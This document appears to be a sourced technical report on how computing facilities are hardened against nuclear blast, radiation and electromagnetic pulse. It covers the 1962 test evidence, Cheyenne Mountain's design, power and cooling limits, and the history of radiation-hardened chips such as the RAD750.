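# Hardening computing facilities against blast, radiation and electromagnetic pulse

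## What a nuclear explosion does to computers, as learned from the tests up to 1962

Hardening a facility against nuclear attack means designing, building and testing it so that its equipment keeps working through the effects of a nuclear explosion. The practice developed around missile silos and military command posts in the 1950s and 1960s, and engineers have since applied parts of it to communications centres, control rooms and some data centres. Hardened compute means computers inside a site designed and tested to keep working through at least one effect of a nuclear explosion. Protection against one effect may not work against another. For example, a metre of concrete can protect a server from a blast wave but not from an electromagnetic pulse (EMP) that comes in along the power cable.

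Much of the direct evidence comes from above-ground tests, which the United States and the Soviet Union stopped after 1962. Since then, researchers have relied on underground tests, simulators, theory and reanalysis of the old data (Glasstone and Dolan, 1977, *The Electromagnetic Pulse and Its Effects*, a chapter of the US government handbook *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*).

### The parts of an AI data centre

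An AI data centre houses accelerators, which are processors such as GPUs or TPUs built for the arithmetic of AI models. Each server holds several accelerators and each rack holds many servers, and one rack of recent machines can draw 100 kilowatts or more. The electricity usually comes from the grid through large transformers. If the grid fails, batteries supply power until diesel generators start. Pumps circulate water or another coolant to carry heat to chillers or cooling towers, which are usually outdoors or on the roof. Short copper and optical links connect the accelerators to one another, and optical fibre connects the building to its users. If the cooling stops, the accelerators must shut down within minutes, so a site can lose all its computing even if no chip is damaged.

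Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Thousands of accelerators work on one calculation for weeks or months and continually exchange results, so one failure can halt them all until operators restart from the last saved copy. Running a trained model does not change its parameters. Even a large model fits on a few servers at most, and each copy runs independently of the others. A site that lost nine-tenths of its accelerators could therefore still run a model on the rest if it had the parameters, electricity and cooling, but it could not continue a large training run at anything near the old pace.

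### Blast, ground shock, heat and radiation

The blast wave does most of the damage near an explosion. Engineers describe its strength by overpressure, the air pressure above normal, in kilopascals (kPa) or pounds per square inch (psi); 1 psi is about 6.9 kPa. An overpressure of 2 psi pushes on a wall 10 metres long and 5 metres high with a force equal to the weight of about 70 tonnes. Ordinary commercial walls and roofs cannot reliably bear such loads, and chillers and cooling towers outside the building are directly exposed to the blast.

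The distance at which a given overpressure occurs grows only with the cube root of the explosive yield, because the energy spreads through a volume and a volume grows with the cube of its radius:

D₂ = D₁ × (W₂ / W₁)^(1/3)

Here D is the distance and W the yield, and the rule applies to bursts whose heights scale in the same way. Glasstone and Dolan put an overpressure of 2 psi at 8 miles (13 km) from a 1-megaton burst. A 125-kiloton weapon has one-eighth of the yield, and the cube root of one-eighth is one-half, so the same pressure reaches 4 miles. An 8-megaton weapon would reach 16 miles. Many small warheads therefore cover more ground than one large warhead of the same total yield. Eight 125-kiloton warheads put twice as much area under 2 psi as a single 1-megaton burst, if the areas they cover do not overlap.

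Putting a site underground protects it from the air blast but leaves it exposed to ground shock. The blast wave presses on the surface, and a burst at ground level also sends energy directly into the earth. The resulting motion suddenly moves the building relative to its contents, toppling racks, cracking coolant pipes, and breaking cables where they enter a wall that has moved.

The explosion gives off heat as a flash of light and infrared radiation that lasts for seconds and can start fires over a wide area. A thin layer of soil or concrete stops the flash. The fires are harder to protect against because diesel generators and their operators need air, and the air intakes can draw in smoke.

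An explosion also emits gamma rays and neutrons, mostly in its first moments. *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I* puts their effective range at several kilometres in sea-level air, and states that a person close enough to receive a lethal dose would more probably be killed immediately by the blast or the flash. Similarly, an ordinary building would collapse before radiation mattered to the servers inside. In a structure strong enough to survive, this prompt radiation can still upset or degrade chips. Engineers measure the absorbed dose in rad or gray (1 gray is 100 rad).

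Fallout is radioactive dust that settles downwind, mostly from bursts near the ground. Commercial chips generally tolerate larger doses of radiation than people do, so fallout would threaten a data centre mainly by endangering its staff. For days or weeks, nobody could safely go outside to refuel a generator, change a clogged filter or repair a cooling tower.

### How gamma rays become an electromagnetic pulse

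EMP from a high-altitude explosion dominates the later history of hardening because, unlike all the effects described so far, it does not weaken quickly with distance. Equipment failed unexpectedly in the atmospheric tests of the early 1950s, but engineers did not recognise how vulnerable electrical systems might be until around 1960.

The pulse begins when gamma rays knock electrons out of air molecules, which is called the Compton effect. The light electrons fly outward faster than the heavy positive ions, and within about a hundredth of a microsecond this separation of charge produces a strong electric field. In perfectly uniform air, the field would point outward equally in all directions and no energy would radiate. When a bomb explodes at the surface, the ground absorbs the downward gamma rays, so the electrons form a net vertical current that radiates like an antenna as it changes.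 Glasstone and Dolan place the strongest fields within 2 to 5 miles of a surface burst and consider some threat possible out to 8 miles, the distance of the 2-psi example above. A surface burst's pulse is therefore mainly a concern for sites that could survive the blast.

A burst above about 19 miles (30 km) produces its pulse differently. Gamma rays travel down through very thin air until they reach a layer centred 25 to 30 miles up, where they free many electrons. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them radiate a pulse towards the ground. The field at the surface is only a tenth to a hundredth as strong as inside the source region of a surface burst, but it extends to the horizon in every direction. For a burst at height h above an Earth of radius R, the horizon is roughly √(2Rh) away. A height of 50 miles (80 km) gives about 1,000 km, close to Glasstone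 and Dolan's 600 miles. They estimate that a burst 200 miles above the centre of the United States could affect almost the whole country, at distances where blast and fallout would be negligible.

Engineers call this wide-area pulse HEMP, for high-altitude EMP, and divide it into three parts by time. The Department of Energy's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Waveform Application Guide* (2023) uses the same division to help infrastructure owners assess their equipment.

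E1 is the fast pulse from the turning electrons and lasts from about a nanosecond to a microsecond. For studies of the power grid and other critical infrastructure, the Department of Energy (2021) recommended a waveform that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, had already published:

E(t) = E₀ × k × (e^(−at) − e^(−bt))

The constants are k = 1.3, a = 4 × 10⁷ per second and b = 6 × 10⁸ per second, and E₀ is 50 kilovolts per metre. The constant b governs the rise, a governs the decay, and k scales the curve so that its peak equals E₀. The field peaks about 5 nanoseconds after it begins and has dropped to half its peak by 24 nanoseconds. Such a fast pulse can induce harmful voltages in quite short conductors, including the data cables between adjacent cabinets.

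E2 lasts from about a microsecond to a second after the explosion. It comes from scattered gamma rays and from gamma rays that the bomb's neutrons generate in the air, and it resembles the pulse from a nearby lightning stroke. The US government's National Coordinating Center for Communications treats E2 as the lesser concern in its *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019), because measures against E1 and lightning typically protect against it too.

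E3 comes from disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field rather than from gamma rays. In about the first ten seconds, the fireball, which conducts electricity, expands and pushes the field aside. From about 10 to 300 seconds, a heated patch of the upper atmosphere rises through the field lines, a stage specialists call the heave. Both motions change the magnetic field at the ground, which induces a slowly varying electric field there. The National Coordinating Center's planning value for the contiguous United States is 85 volts per kilometre, nearly 600,000 times weaker than the peak of E1. That is too weak to affect a server directly, so E3 threatens a data centre mainly through the loss of grid power. The voltage accumulates along power lines, and a uniform field of that strength along a 100 km line amounts to 8,500 volts. WBDG, an online building guide that US federal agencies use, describes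 the result as surges of hundreds to thousands of amperes, which can overheat the cores and windings of transformers.

Glasstone and Dolan found from simulator work that computers and other solid-state equipment are particularly sensitive to a pulse, vacuum-tube equipment less so, and high-voltage motors and transformers least of all. This ranking applies to fast pulses; E3 can damage transformers by a different mechanism. Any device is more vulnerable if it is connected to a long cable, pipe or antenna, because a larger conductor collects more energy. Glasstone and Dolan cautioned that the simulator results were not definitive, because the energy that reaches a component depends on the details of its circuit.

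### Starfish Prime, July 1962

The best-known evidence comes from Starfish Prime, a US test with a yield of nearly 1.5 megatons. The bomb exploded 400 km above Johnston Atoll in the Pacific, some 1,400 km from Honolulu, at about 11 pm Hawaiian time on 8 July 1962. Glasstone and Dolan describe the simultaneous failure of 30 strings of street lights on Oahu as one of the best authenticated cases of EMP damage. They also cite reports that hundreds of burglar alarms rang and many circuit breakers opened.

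They gave no source for the street lights. For *Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?*, Vittitoe (1989) of Sandia National Laboratories consulted maintenance notes, newspapers and the men who had done the repairs. The 30 strings were about 1% of the island's street lights. The incomplete repair records listed 23 of them, and the foreman remembered many more. A local newspaper reported in 1967 that about 300 lamps had gone dark, which would be only 15 strings at the usual 20 lamps per string. Even the low counts exceed the roughly four failures that a severe storm typically caused.

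The damage was slight. In every failed circuit, the fault was in a cutout, a pair of small lead discs with a plastic washer between them. Excess voltage made a spark jump between the discs and fuse them, so the current bypassed the lamps. No lamp filament broke, and a lineman could repair a cutout in about five minutes. An electrical engineer watching from a hillside near Pearl Harbor saw no street lights go out.

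By Vittitoe's estimate, the pulse was just strong enough to cause the street light failures in Honolulu, which fits the fact that a few strings failed and most did not. He took the peak field there, 5.6 kilovolts per metre, from an earlier calculation rather than a measurement, and judged it accurate to within a factor of two. On one street whose layout he could reconstruct, the wires ran at an angle that let the voltage build up as the pulse swept along them, until the reflection from the ground arrived after about 10 nanoseconds and began to cancel it. He estimated that this put about 950 volts across the cutout, on top of whatever the line already carried. Cutouts of that type broke down at roughly 1,000 to 1,200 volts. He rejected the explanation that the flash had tripped the lights' photocells, because the cells had built-in delays and nobody had seen the lights switch.

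The streetlight failures are good evidence that a high-altitude burst can damage equipment far away, but they are a poor guide to how much damage to expect. The IEC waveform peaks at nine times the field Vittitoe used and reaches that peak in about 5 nanoseconds instead of 59. He noted that either a stronger field or a faster rise would have caused more failures. However, street lighting on long overhead wires is among the most exposed civilian equipment, so other equipment may be less vulnerable.

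Computer.rip's *street lighting and nuclear war* (2021), a secondary account, mentions damage to several US military satellites. Above the atmosphere, nothing absorbs a bomb's gamma rays and X-rays, which can drive currents within a satellite's structure. The usual explanation for the losses after Starfish Prime is slower damage from energetic electrons, which the explosion left trapped in the Earth's magnetic field and which satellites flew through for months. Computers on the ground face neither problem, though they may lose their satellite links.

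### The Soviet tests over Kazakhstan, autumn 1962

The Soviet Union exploded three 300-kiloton warheads high above Kazakhstan in the autumn of 1962. These tests matter more for a data centre than Starfish Prime does, because they took place over land with long power and telephone lines, but they are less well documented. Few outsiders knew of the damage they caused until Vladimir Loborev, a Russian scientist, described it at a conference in Bordeaux in 1994. *Soviet Test 184*, by the independent engineer Emanuelson, is the fullest English account and compares the published papers with later retellings.

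Test 184, at a height of 290 km, did most of the damage. The best-documented case is an overhead telephone line 570 km long, which Vasily Greetsai and colleagues analysed in an engineering journal in 1998. Repeater stations divided the line into sections of 40 to 80 km. The pulse induced currents of 1,500 to 3,400 amperes, every gas-filled overvoltage protector fired, and every fuse blew. Loborev also reported that military diesel generators failed, usually some time after the explosions, because the pulse had punctured the insulation at a weak point in the windings and the generator's own voltage then burned through it. Data centres also depend on diesel generators for backup power.

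The evidence for damage to the power cable is weaker. Emanuelson writes that E3 disabled a shielded power line buried 90 cm deep, which ran from what is now Astana towards Almaty. He puts the magnetic disturbance near Karaganda at 1,300 nanotesla per minute, compared with 480 in the solar storm that brought down Quebec's grid in 1989. But he doubts the reported length of 1,000 km, which seems impossible for a single alternating-current cable. Several sources agree that the pulse started a fire in the Karaganda power plant. He could trace the stronger claim, that it destroyed the plant, only to one line, "Destruction of the power supply at Karaganda," in the notes of a 1995 meeting between Russian and American scientists.

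Measurements from these tests still shape civilian planning. The military's worst-case waveforms are not available for commercial use, so *Recommended E3 Waveform for Critical Infrastructures* (2017), by the EMP Commission that the US Congress set up, evaluated open measurements from two of the Soviet explosions instead. The National Coordinating Center refers planners to that waveform alongside its figure of 85 volts per kilometre.

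Neither country's tests exposed anything like a modern chip. The Space Review has published the claim that today's integrated circuits are about a million times more sensitive to E1 than the electronics of the early 1960s. But sensitivity on a laboratory bench is not enough to predict damage in a building, and engineers still disagree about how much damage there would be.

### Four grades of protection

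Because the effects differ so much, "bunker" and "hardened" tell a reader little about what a site could survive. Four grades separate the cases:

- Deep nuclear-hardened sites lie under rock or thick cover, and their engineers designed them against overpressure, ground shock and EMP from nuclear explosions, including nearby ones.
- EMP-tested sites have a metal shield and protected cable entries whose performance somebody has measured. Engineers rate a shield in decibels; one of 80 dB weakens a field 10,000-fold, which would bring 50 kilovolts per metre down to 5 volts per metre. The grade implies nothing about blast.
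- Sites protected against conventional attack only have walls, buried rooms or guards meant to stop ordinary bombs, vehicles or intruders. Nobody has tested them against a nuclear effect.
- Merely underground sites occupy a mine, cave or basement, and depth is all that their owners can point to.

Burying a computing facility does not fully protect it from electromagnetic pulse. Soil absorbs the high-frequency part of the pulse, so deeply buried cables generally collect less energy than overhead ones. But a data centre in a mine still takes its power from lines on the surface, and if the accounts from Kazakhstan are right, 90 cm of earth did not protect a shielded cable from E3, the slow, low-frequency part of the pulse.

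## Cheyenne Mountain and other deep command sites, from the 1960s to now

A small number of military command posts under rock have the strongest protection against blast. The United States built the first in the early 1950s at Raven Rock, a mountain in southern Pennsylvania, as a fallback for the Pentagon. *Those Magnificent Men and their Atomic Machines* (2012), a blog on nuclear history, appears to rate it at only 30 psi (about 200 kPa) of overpressure. The blog gives 50 psi for the civilian bunker at Mount Weather, 70 for the White House shelter, 100 for Camp David and up to 2,000 for modern missile silos. Planners could accept low figures because they expected an attack by bombers. Radar in the far north would give two hours' warning, and a helicopter could carry the president to Raven Rock in thirty minutes. The hydrogen bomb weakened this reasoning, because a near miss by a megaton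 weapon could do as much damage as a direct hit by an older atomic bomb.

In the late 1950s the Air Force also planned hardened computing on a larger scale. Hardened underground "Super Combat Centers" would have taken over part of the work of SAGE, its computer network for directing interceptors against Soviet bombers. According to a history held by the National Security Archive, the Department of Defense first cut the programme from ten hardened sites to seven. A departmental study then recommended against hardening SAGE at all because of the cost, and the Air Force cancelled the centres on 30 March 1960.

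Cheyenne Mountain, near Colorado Springs, escaped those cuts. It houses a command centre for the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), through which the United States and Canada watch for attacks by aircraft and missiles. The U.S. Air Force's *Environmental Assessment for One-Megawatt Solar Array at Cheyenne Mountain Air Force Station* (2010) traces the project to 1956, when the commander of US air defence asked to replace a cramped surface building that was vulnerable to sabotage and attack. Excavation began in May 1961, and the centre became fully operational in early 1966, at a cost of $142 million.

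### Rock, tunnels, doors and springs

About 2,000 feet (600 metres) of granite covers the Cheyenne Mountain complex, though published figures range from 1,800 to 2,500 feet. A blast against the mountainside sends a compression wave into the rock. The wave weakens as it spreads, but when it reaches the roof of a chamber, it reflects and pulls the rock apart. Rock withstands pulling much less well than squeezing, so slabs can break off and fall. The builders therefore clamped the rock together with about 115,000 steel bolts. Repairs to a fault in the ceiling continued until May 1964, after the rest of the excavation was nearly complete.

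The entrances are weaker than the rock. The fullest public description of them is *Pinetree Line Miscellaneous*, a page last updated in 2005 on the site of the C&E Museum, a Canadian military museum. A tunnel nine-tenths of a mile long runs through the mountain from a north portal to a south portal. The blast doors are set to one side of the tunnel, about a third of a mile from the north portal, so a blast wave that enters one portal can pass the doors and leave through the other portal. If the tunnel ended at the doors, the wave would hit them head-on and reflect, which can multiply its pressure several times.

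Cheyenne Mountain has two main blast doors, one behind the other, each weighing 25 tons and at least three feet thick. They can close in 40 seconds, according to Roughton's *Beyond the Blast Doors*, an official feature for the site's fiftieth anniversary in 2016. The doors open outwards, so blast pressure would push them against their frames.

Air, exhaust, water, fuel and sewage lines need openings too. Valves set in concrete bulkheads can shut each line when sensors at the portals detect a blast wave. The wave travels faster than sound and would cover a third of a mile in under 1.6 seconds, so no operator could close the valves in time.

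The ground shock still reaches the seven chambers, which form a grid, with three running one way and four the other. They hold 15 steel buildings that do not touch the walls or roof. The buildings stand on about 1,300 steel springs, each weighing about 1,000 pounds, and can move 12 inches in any direction. Because the springs are soft and the buildings heavy, the buildings move little when the rock jerks back and forth. Route Fifty's *Computers, bodies warm up DOD's cold mountain*, from 1998, reports that the springs reduce the shock from 13 g to 1 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of gravity. Flexible passages join the buildings so that they don't tear one another open as they move. In the early years the staff also tied the computers to the floor to stop them tipping over, but they later stopped doing this for smaller machines.

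### The design blast, and what accuracy did to it

The Government Accountability Office's *Defense Infrastructure* (2007) describes Cheyenne Mountain only as built to withstand a strike by a "multimegaton-yield" weapon. A 1966 NORAD paper specified weapons of up to 30 megatons and an overpressure of 600 psi (4,100 kPa) at the surface of the mountain. These figures come from a note in Military Wiki's *Cheyenne Mountain nuclear bunker*, which is generally a weak source, but the note quotes a published Air Force history that cites the NORAD paper.

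The wiki's main text adds that the explosion would be within one nautical mile, or 1.85 km. The three numbers are consistent, since a standard formula for surface bursts gives 600 psi at about 1.8 km from a 30-megaton explosion. *The Secret World of NORAD* (Behar, 2018), a magazine article based on a tour of the site, gives the yield as 30 kilotons, which is probably a mistake. A weapon of that size would produce 600 psi only within about 180 metres, and designers in the age of the hydrogen bomb would not have dug so deep to protect against it.

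On these figures, the engineers designed the mountain to survive a near miss by an enormous bomb. The cube-root rule for blast shows how much that depends on the attacker's aim. If d is the distance by which a warhead misses, the yield W needed to put 600 psi on the target is roughly:

W = 30 megatons × (d / 1.85 km)³

A 30-megaton explosion 1.85 km away produces about the same blast pressure as a 1-megaton explosion at 600 metres, or one of less than 130 kilotons at 300 metres. Halving the miss distance therefore helps an attacker as much as multiplying the yield by eight. Intercontinental missiles of the early 1960s typically missed by a kilometre or more, while later ones land within a few hundred metres of their targets or closer. An attacker can also send several missiles at the same site.

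An accurate warhead might not reach the chambers. A 1-megaton burst on hard rock leaves a crater some tens of metres deep, far short of the 600 metres needed. But an attacker could disable the site without reaching the computers. Collapsed portals would block the air the generators need, and broken cables and antennas would cut the computers off from the radars and satellites whose data they process. The shock through the rock could also exceed what the springs can absorb.

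The military came to much the same view. Patton's *Going Ballistic!* (1999), a report for *Wired* from inside the mountain, says that by 1980 the Pentagon assumed the site would last no more than about half an hour if the Soviet Union targeted it. Planners relied instead on aircraft and truck convoys, which an enemy would first have to find. The Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Cheyenne Mountain Air Force Station (NORAD), Colorado* likewise reports that the military acknowledges the site could not withstand a direct hit from one of its own missiles. The official 2016 feature is therefore misleading when it describes the site as "built to withstand a direct nuclear attack".

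Some planners in the 1960s wanted deeper sites. The War Zone's *The Pentagon's Plan to Build a Secret Super Command Bunker* describes a proposed command centre 3,500 feet below Washington and a similar one that Strategic Air Command explored in 1962 for its headquarters. The government built neither.

### Six decades of computers in one cave

The first large machine in the command centre was a Philco 212, a transistorised mainframe that arrived in May 1965. Others followed for missile warning and satellite tracking. According to Patton, by May 1966, a month after NORAD moved in, the generals were asking for a complete overhaul. The replacement took until 1979, when the Air Force declared that it had "equivalent operational capability" to the old system.

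The new system soon produced the site's best-known failures, which physical hardening could not have prevented. In 1979 somebody mistook data from a simulated war for real data, and NORAD notified the Pentagon of a Soviet missile attack. It took about eight minutes to establish that there was none. In 1980 a failed chip in a communications computer caused another false warning.

The next overhaul cost $1.8 billion and took most of two decades. In the mid-1980s six upgrade projects were under way, each with its own commander, and all fell behind schedule. By the end of the 1990s the complex ran more than 12 million lines of code, written in 27 languages, on 34 systems. One piece of software multiplied the estimated yield of explosions by ten until programmers corrected it in 1997. The main processors had only 512 megabytes of memory in total, and 50 simultaneous targets could overwhelm the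 tracking display. Patton noted that an ordinary office server of the time was more powerful.

In 1998 Cheyenne Mountain held 50 mainframes, 40 high-end workstations and more than 450 PCs. The warning system was hard to replace because it had to keep running during the work, which one general compared to changing a jet's engines in flight. Another upgrade began in 2000. GAO (2006) found its oversight ineffective and recommended that the Air Force limit new development to critical needs until the Department of Defense had weighed the costs against the benefits.

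In July 2006 the commander of NORAD announced that daily operations would move to Peterson Air Force Base, on the other side of Colorado Springs. Officials told GAO that the threat of an intercontinental missile strike was low. They also wanted a single command centre, because exercises in 2005 had shown that running two slowed urgent decisions. The commander expected to save $150 million to $200 million a year, but his staff could not produce documents to support the estimate.

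An internal analysis had already concluded that duplicating the mountain's systems at Peterson would cost too much. The plan therefore moved the command and warning work but left the core computers in the mountain to send data to the new centre. In 2007 officials were still studying whether the terminals at Peterson would need hardening against EMP. By mid-2008 the mountain had become the alternate command centre, a role it still has, and crews could bring it into full operation within about an hour.

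### EMP and the claims made since 2015

Concern about EMP revived interest in the mountain. In 2015 the Air Force awarded Raytheon a $700 million contract to maintain and modernise the warning systems, including those inside the complex. Admiral William Gortney, then commander of NORAD, told reporters that the Department of Defense was moving to "put capability" into the mountain because of its protection against EMP (Air Force Magazine, 2016).

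Much of the daily work had moved to Peterson, but most of the machines had stayed in the mountain, so the common description of this as the military moving back in overstates the change. Behar reported in 2018 that all the computing resources "still remain at the mountain" and connect to Peterson by fibre-optic cable, which fits the plan GAO described in 2007. Air Force Magazine reported that between 350 and 580 people were inside the mountain at any given time in 2016. The public record does not show which equipment was installed there after 2015.

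The strongest official claims date from 2016, when Steven Rose, deputy director of the unit that runs Cheyenne Mountain, told Air Force Magazine that it was still the Defense Department's only underground complex that was "HEMP-certified", presumably under the military's EMP standards. He also said its floor space was "full". *October is Air Force Energy Action Month* (Simpson, 2017), another official article, again called it a hardened facility with protection against high-altitude EMP.

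Officials have explained the site's EMP protection in different ways. Gortney said in 2015 that the site was EMP-hardened because of how it was built but "wasn't really designed to be that way". Rose said in 2016 that the designers had considered EMP from the start as one effect of a nuclear blast, and that the granite was a natural shield. In 2018 he also cited the buildings' steel walls.

The steel is probably more important than the granite, because E1 can bypass the rock along cables, pipes and tunnels. Each building has a shell of continuously welded steel plates three-eighths of an inch (9.5 mm) thick, and the C&E Museum credits the metal walls and tunnels with weakening the pulse. Such a shell works only if the builders also protect its points of entry, where doors, ducts and cables pierce it. Neither Rose nor Gortney published measurements, so the certification rests on their statements.

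If they are right, Cheyenne Mountain belongs to two of the four grades of protection, deep nuclear-hardened and EMP-tested. Its defenders can make a good case for the EMP protection, because a HEMP attack might involve a single weapon hundreds of kilometres up, and a site that keeps computing through it would be valuable even if an accurate warhead could destroy it. One commander went further in 2016 and said the systems inside "will continue through whatever happens", but nothing in the record supports that claim.

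### Electricity, water and heat

Electrical power, as well as floor space, limited the computers the mountain could hold. The site's electricity normally comes from outside, mainly from the city of Colorado Springs. If that supply fails, control systems disconnect the site from the grid and shut off less important equipment. About 1,500 batteries carry the load for some minutes until six diesel generators start.

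The six generators produce 1,750 kilowatts each, or 10.5 megawatts if all are running. The original six produced 956 kilowatts each. In 2009 the station, including the buildings outside the mountain, used 33,126 megawatt-hours, an average of 3.8 megawatts.

The fuel store holds about 500,000 gallons of diesel. A large generator gets roughly 14 kilowatt-hours from a gallon, so the store would last about 11 weeks at 2009's average load and four weeks with all the generators at full power. These estimates fit the public claims, which range from a month for several hundred people to "months" for the essential electronics. The engines need air, so the air valves have to reopen soon after a blast wave passes, whatever the conditions outside. Filters can then remove radioactive dust.

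Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat. Although the cave's rock stays at 50 to 55°F (10 to 13°C), the complex has no furnaces, because its computers, machinery and people produce so much heat that engineers have to cool it. In 1998 the site had 2,250 tons of air-conditioning equipment, which circulated chilled water to each building. A ton of refrigeration removes 3.5 kilowatts of heat, so the equipment could remove about 7.9 megawatts. The chillers would use perhaps another 1.5 to 2 megawatts of electricity at full load, so the cooling capacity is quite well matched to that of the generators.

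By these figures, the complex could power and cool at most about 7 megawatts of computers if the military removed everything else. If the present missions stayed, it might have room for another 4 megawatts, minus any reserve kept in case a generator failed. These loads equal 40 to 70 of the 100-kilowatt racks in a current AI data centre. The 1998 cooling figure may be out of date, and 1960s buildings designed for people and mainframes might not be able to deliver enough cold water to a few dense racks.

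The chillers must also transfer the heat to something outside the buildings. Rock is a poor heat sink because it conducts heat slowly and warms up around the chambers. Stored water can absorb heat for a while, but published figures for the reservoirs range from 1.5 million to 6 million gallons. If warmed by 30°C, the larger amount would absorb 7.9 megawatts for about four days and the smaller amount for about one day. A spring inside the mountain supplies up to 140,000 gallons a day, and warming that water by 30°C would carry away less than 0.8 megawatts. For longer periods, the site would have to evaporate water or blow the heat out through its tunnels and shafts, and both methods depend on openings that a nearby explosion could block.

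In 1998, Route Fifty reported GAO's estimate that building the underground complex again would cost $18 billion. Rose valued the complex at the same amount in 2016.

### Raven Rock, Russia and China

Raven Rock remains in use as an alternate command centre for the Pentagon. It originated as a deep nuclear-hardened site, though the 30 psi figure, if correct, is one-twentieth of the pressure Cheyenne Mountain's designers planned for. Rose's statement that Cheyenne Mountain was the only HEMP-certified underground complex implies that Raven Rock lacked that certification in 2016. This inference rests on one official's remark, and Raven Rock may have been certified since.

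Much less is known for certain about Russia's sites. American analysts have long believed that the Soviet Union dug a large complex under Mount Yamantau in the southern Urals. In 1999 Patton wrote only that it "appeared to be" the Russian equivalent of Cheyenne Mountain, and he linked it with two closed settlements nearby, Beloretsk-15 and Beloretsk-16. There is good evidence of the construction, but analysts have only inferred that it was meant as a wartime command post. Western analysts also commonly identify Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain farther north in the Urals, as the site of a command bunker for Russia's missile forces.

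China's military leaders reportedly have a command centre under the Western Hills outside Beijing. In early 2025, analysts studying satellite images of a very large construction site south-west of the city inferred from its deep excavations that it would contain hardened bunkers. Satellite images can show digging, spoil heaps, tunnel entrances and sometimes power lines, but not whether the rooms inside have welded steel shields or computers, so there is almost no direct evidence for estimates of hardened compute in Russia and China.

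## Radiation-hardened chips since the 1960s, and how far they trail AI accelerators

Hundreds of metres of granite shield the computers in Cheyenne Mountain from practically all of a bomb's gamma rays and neutrons. Missiles and satellites cannot carry that much shielding, so they need radiation-hardened chips, which are designed or manufactured to tolerate far more radiation than commercial chips. Much of the early work on these chips was for the guidance computers of nuclear missiles, which might have to fly past other nuclear explosions. The loss of satellites after Starfish Prime gave civilian engineers a similar reason to harden chips.

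### How radiation harms a chip

A processor contains millions or billions of transistors, switches that turn on or off according to the voltage on a part called the gate. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the silicon. Radiation passing through the insulator knocks electrons loose. The electrons soon escape, but some of the positive charges they leave behind stay trapped for months or years. The trapped charge shifts the voltage at which the transistor switches and lets current leak through transistors that should be off. The chip draws more power, slows down and eventually stops working. Engineers measure this gradual damage by the total ionizing dose, the radiation energy the chip has absorbed, usually given in thousands of rad (krad).

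Neutrons and protons can also knock silicon atoms out of place in the crystal, which engineers call displacement damage. The resulting defects trap moving charges. This harms solar cells, light detectors and older types of transistor most, and ordinary logic chips much less.

A single particle can cause an error without lasting damage. A heavy ion, or a fragment of a nucleus struck by a proton, leaves a dense track of free charge in the silicon. If a memory cell collects enough of that charge, its stored bit flips, which is called an upset. Engineers first reported upsets in satellites in 1975. If the flipped bit is in a control circuit, the whole chip may freeze until someone restarts it. Upsets are one kind of single-event effect, and latch-up is a worse kind. The layers of a normal chip form an unintended switch between the power supply and ground, and a particle can turn it on. Current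 then flows until the power goes off, and it can burn out the chip first.

The first gamma rays from a nearby nuclear explosion arrive within a fraction of a microsecond and release charge throughout the chip at once, which natural space radiation does not do. Many bits can flip together, and latch-up can start in many places. These failures depend on the dose rate rather than the total dose. As a rough guide, unhardened chips begin to fail at 10 million to 100 million rad per second. A pulse of 100 million rad per second that lasts 50 billionths of a second delivers only 5 rad, too little to noticeably shorten the chip's life. A chip with a high total-dose rating can therefore still crash in the burst.

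### Insulators, votes and spare bits

In 1963 Harold Manasevit, a chemist at the company that made the guidance computers for Minuteman missiles, grew a film of silicon on sapphire, an insulator. A transistor in such a thin film has little silicon from which to collect stray charge, and the insulator breaks the current path that causes latch-up. Manufacturers later got the same benefits more cheaply by burying a layer of silicon dioxide under the transistors, a method called silicon-on-insulator. The buried layer can trap charge, so it helps more against upsets and radiation bursts than against total dose.

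Designers also change the layout. They draw transistors with ring-shaped gates, which have no edges for current to leak along, and surround groups of transistors with guard rings that drain stray charge. These changes take up area and slow the chip.

Another remedy is to build each circuit three times and let the copies vote. If each copy fails independently with probability p in some interval, the vote comes out wrong only when at least two fail:

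P(wrong) = 3p² − 2p³

If p is one in a thousand, that is about three in a million. Voting takes more than three times the circuitry and power. It also relies on the copies failing independently, but a gamma flash hits all three at once. Military designers therefore sometimes add a detector that senses the flash, briefly cuts the power and restarts the computer from protected memory.

Memory needs less duplication. A common error-correcting code adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which is enough to correct one wrong bit and detect two. In a process called scrubbing, the computer also reads through its memory at intervals and repairs single errors before a second one occurs in the same word.

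Metal shielding works unevenly. A few millimetres of aluminium stop most electrons, but energetic protons and cosmic rays go through.

*AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026), a survey, recommends combining several of these methods and regularly saving the state of a calculation so that it can resume after a fault. It explains that radiation can corrupt drivers, schedulers and operating systems as well as the model's weights, so a reliable accelerator alone does not make the service reliable.

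As the smallest features on commercial chips shrank from 0.8 to 0.18 micrometres, the total radiation dose the chips typically tolerated rose from 10–20 krad to 40–150 krad, because thinner insulators trap less charge. But their upset rate rose about a hundredfold over the same period, because it took less charge to flip a bit.

### From the RAD750 to NASA's new processor

The best-known hardened processor is the RAD750, made by the defence company BAE Systems. It is a hardened version of the PowerPC 750, which Apple used in its first iMac in 1998. Berger, Bayles and colleagues (2001), who developed it, reported that it ran 240 million instructions per second at 133 MHz, using less than six watts. NASA's Curiosity and Perseverance rovers both run on it.

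BAE Systems still sells the RAD750. Its *RAD750 Component datasheet* (2025) lists a 200 MHz version that performs more than 400 million instructions per second, tolerates 1 million rad and is immune to latch-up. In a harsh geostationary environment, it has fewer than 1.6 upsets per 10 billion bits per day. According to SpaceNews, the US Air Force offers military users either the slower first-generation RAD750, which it calls radiation-tolerant, or one of several faster "strategic" hardened versions. In this field, "strategic" usually means rated for nuclear war.

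A complete computer tolerates much less radiation than its processor. BAE Systems' *RAD750 3U CompactPCI datasheet* (2025) rates the board, with one gigabyte of memory, at 50 krad, a twentieth of the chip's rating. The board should have one upset about every seven and a half years.

BAE Systems says each generation of its processors, from the RAD6000 of the mid-1990s through the RAD750 to the RAD5500 family, has roughly ten times the capability of the last. Published figures for the four-core RAD5545, the fastest of that family, usually give 3.7 billion floating-point operations per second and a tolerated dose of about 1 million rad.

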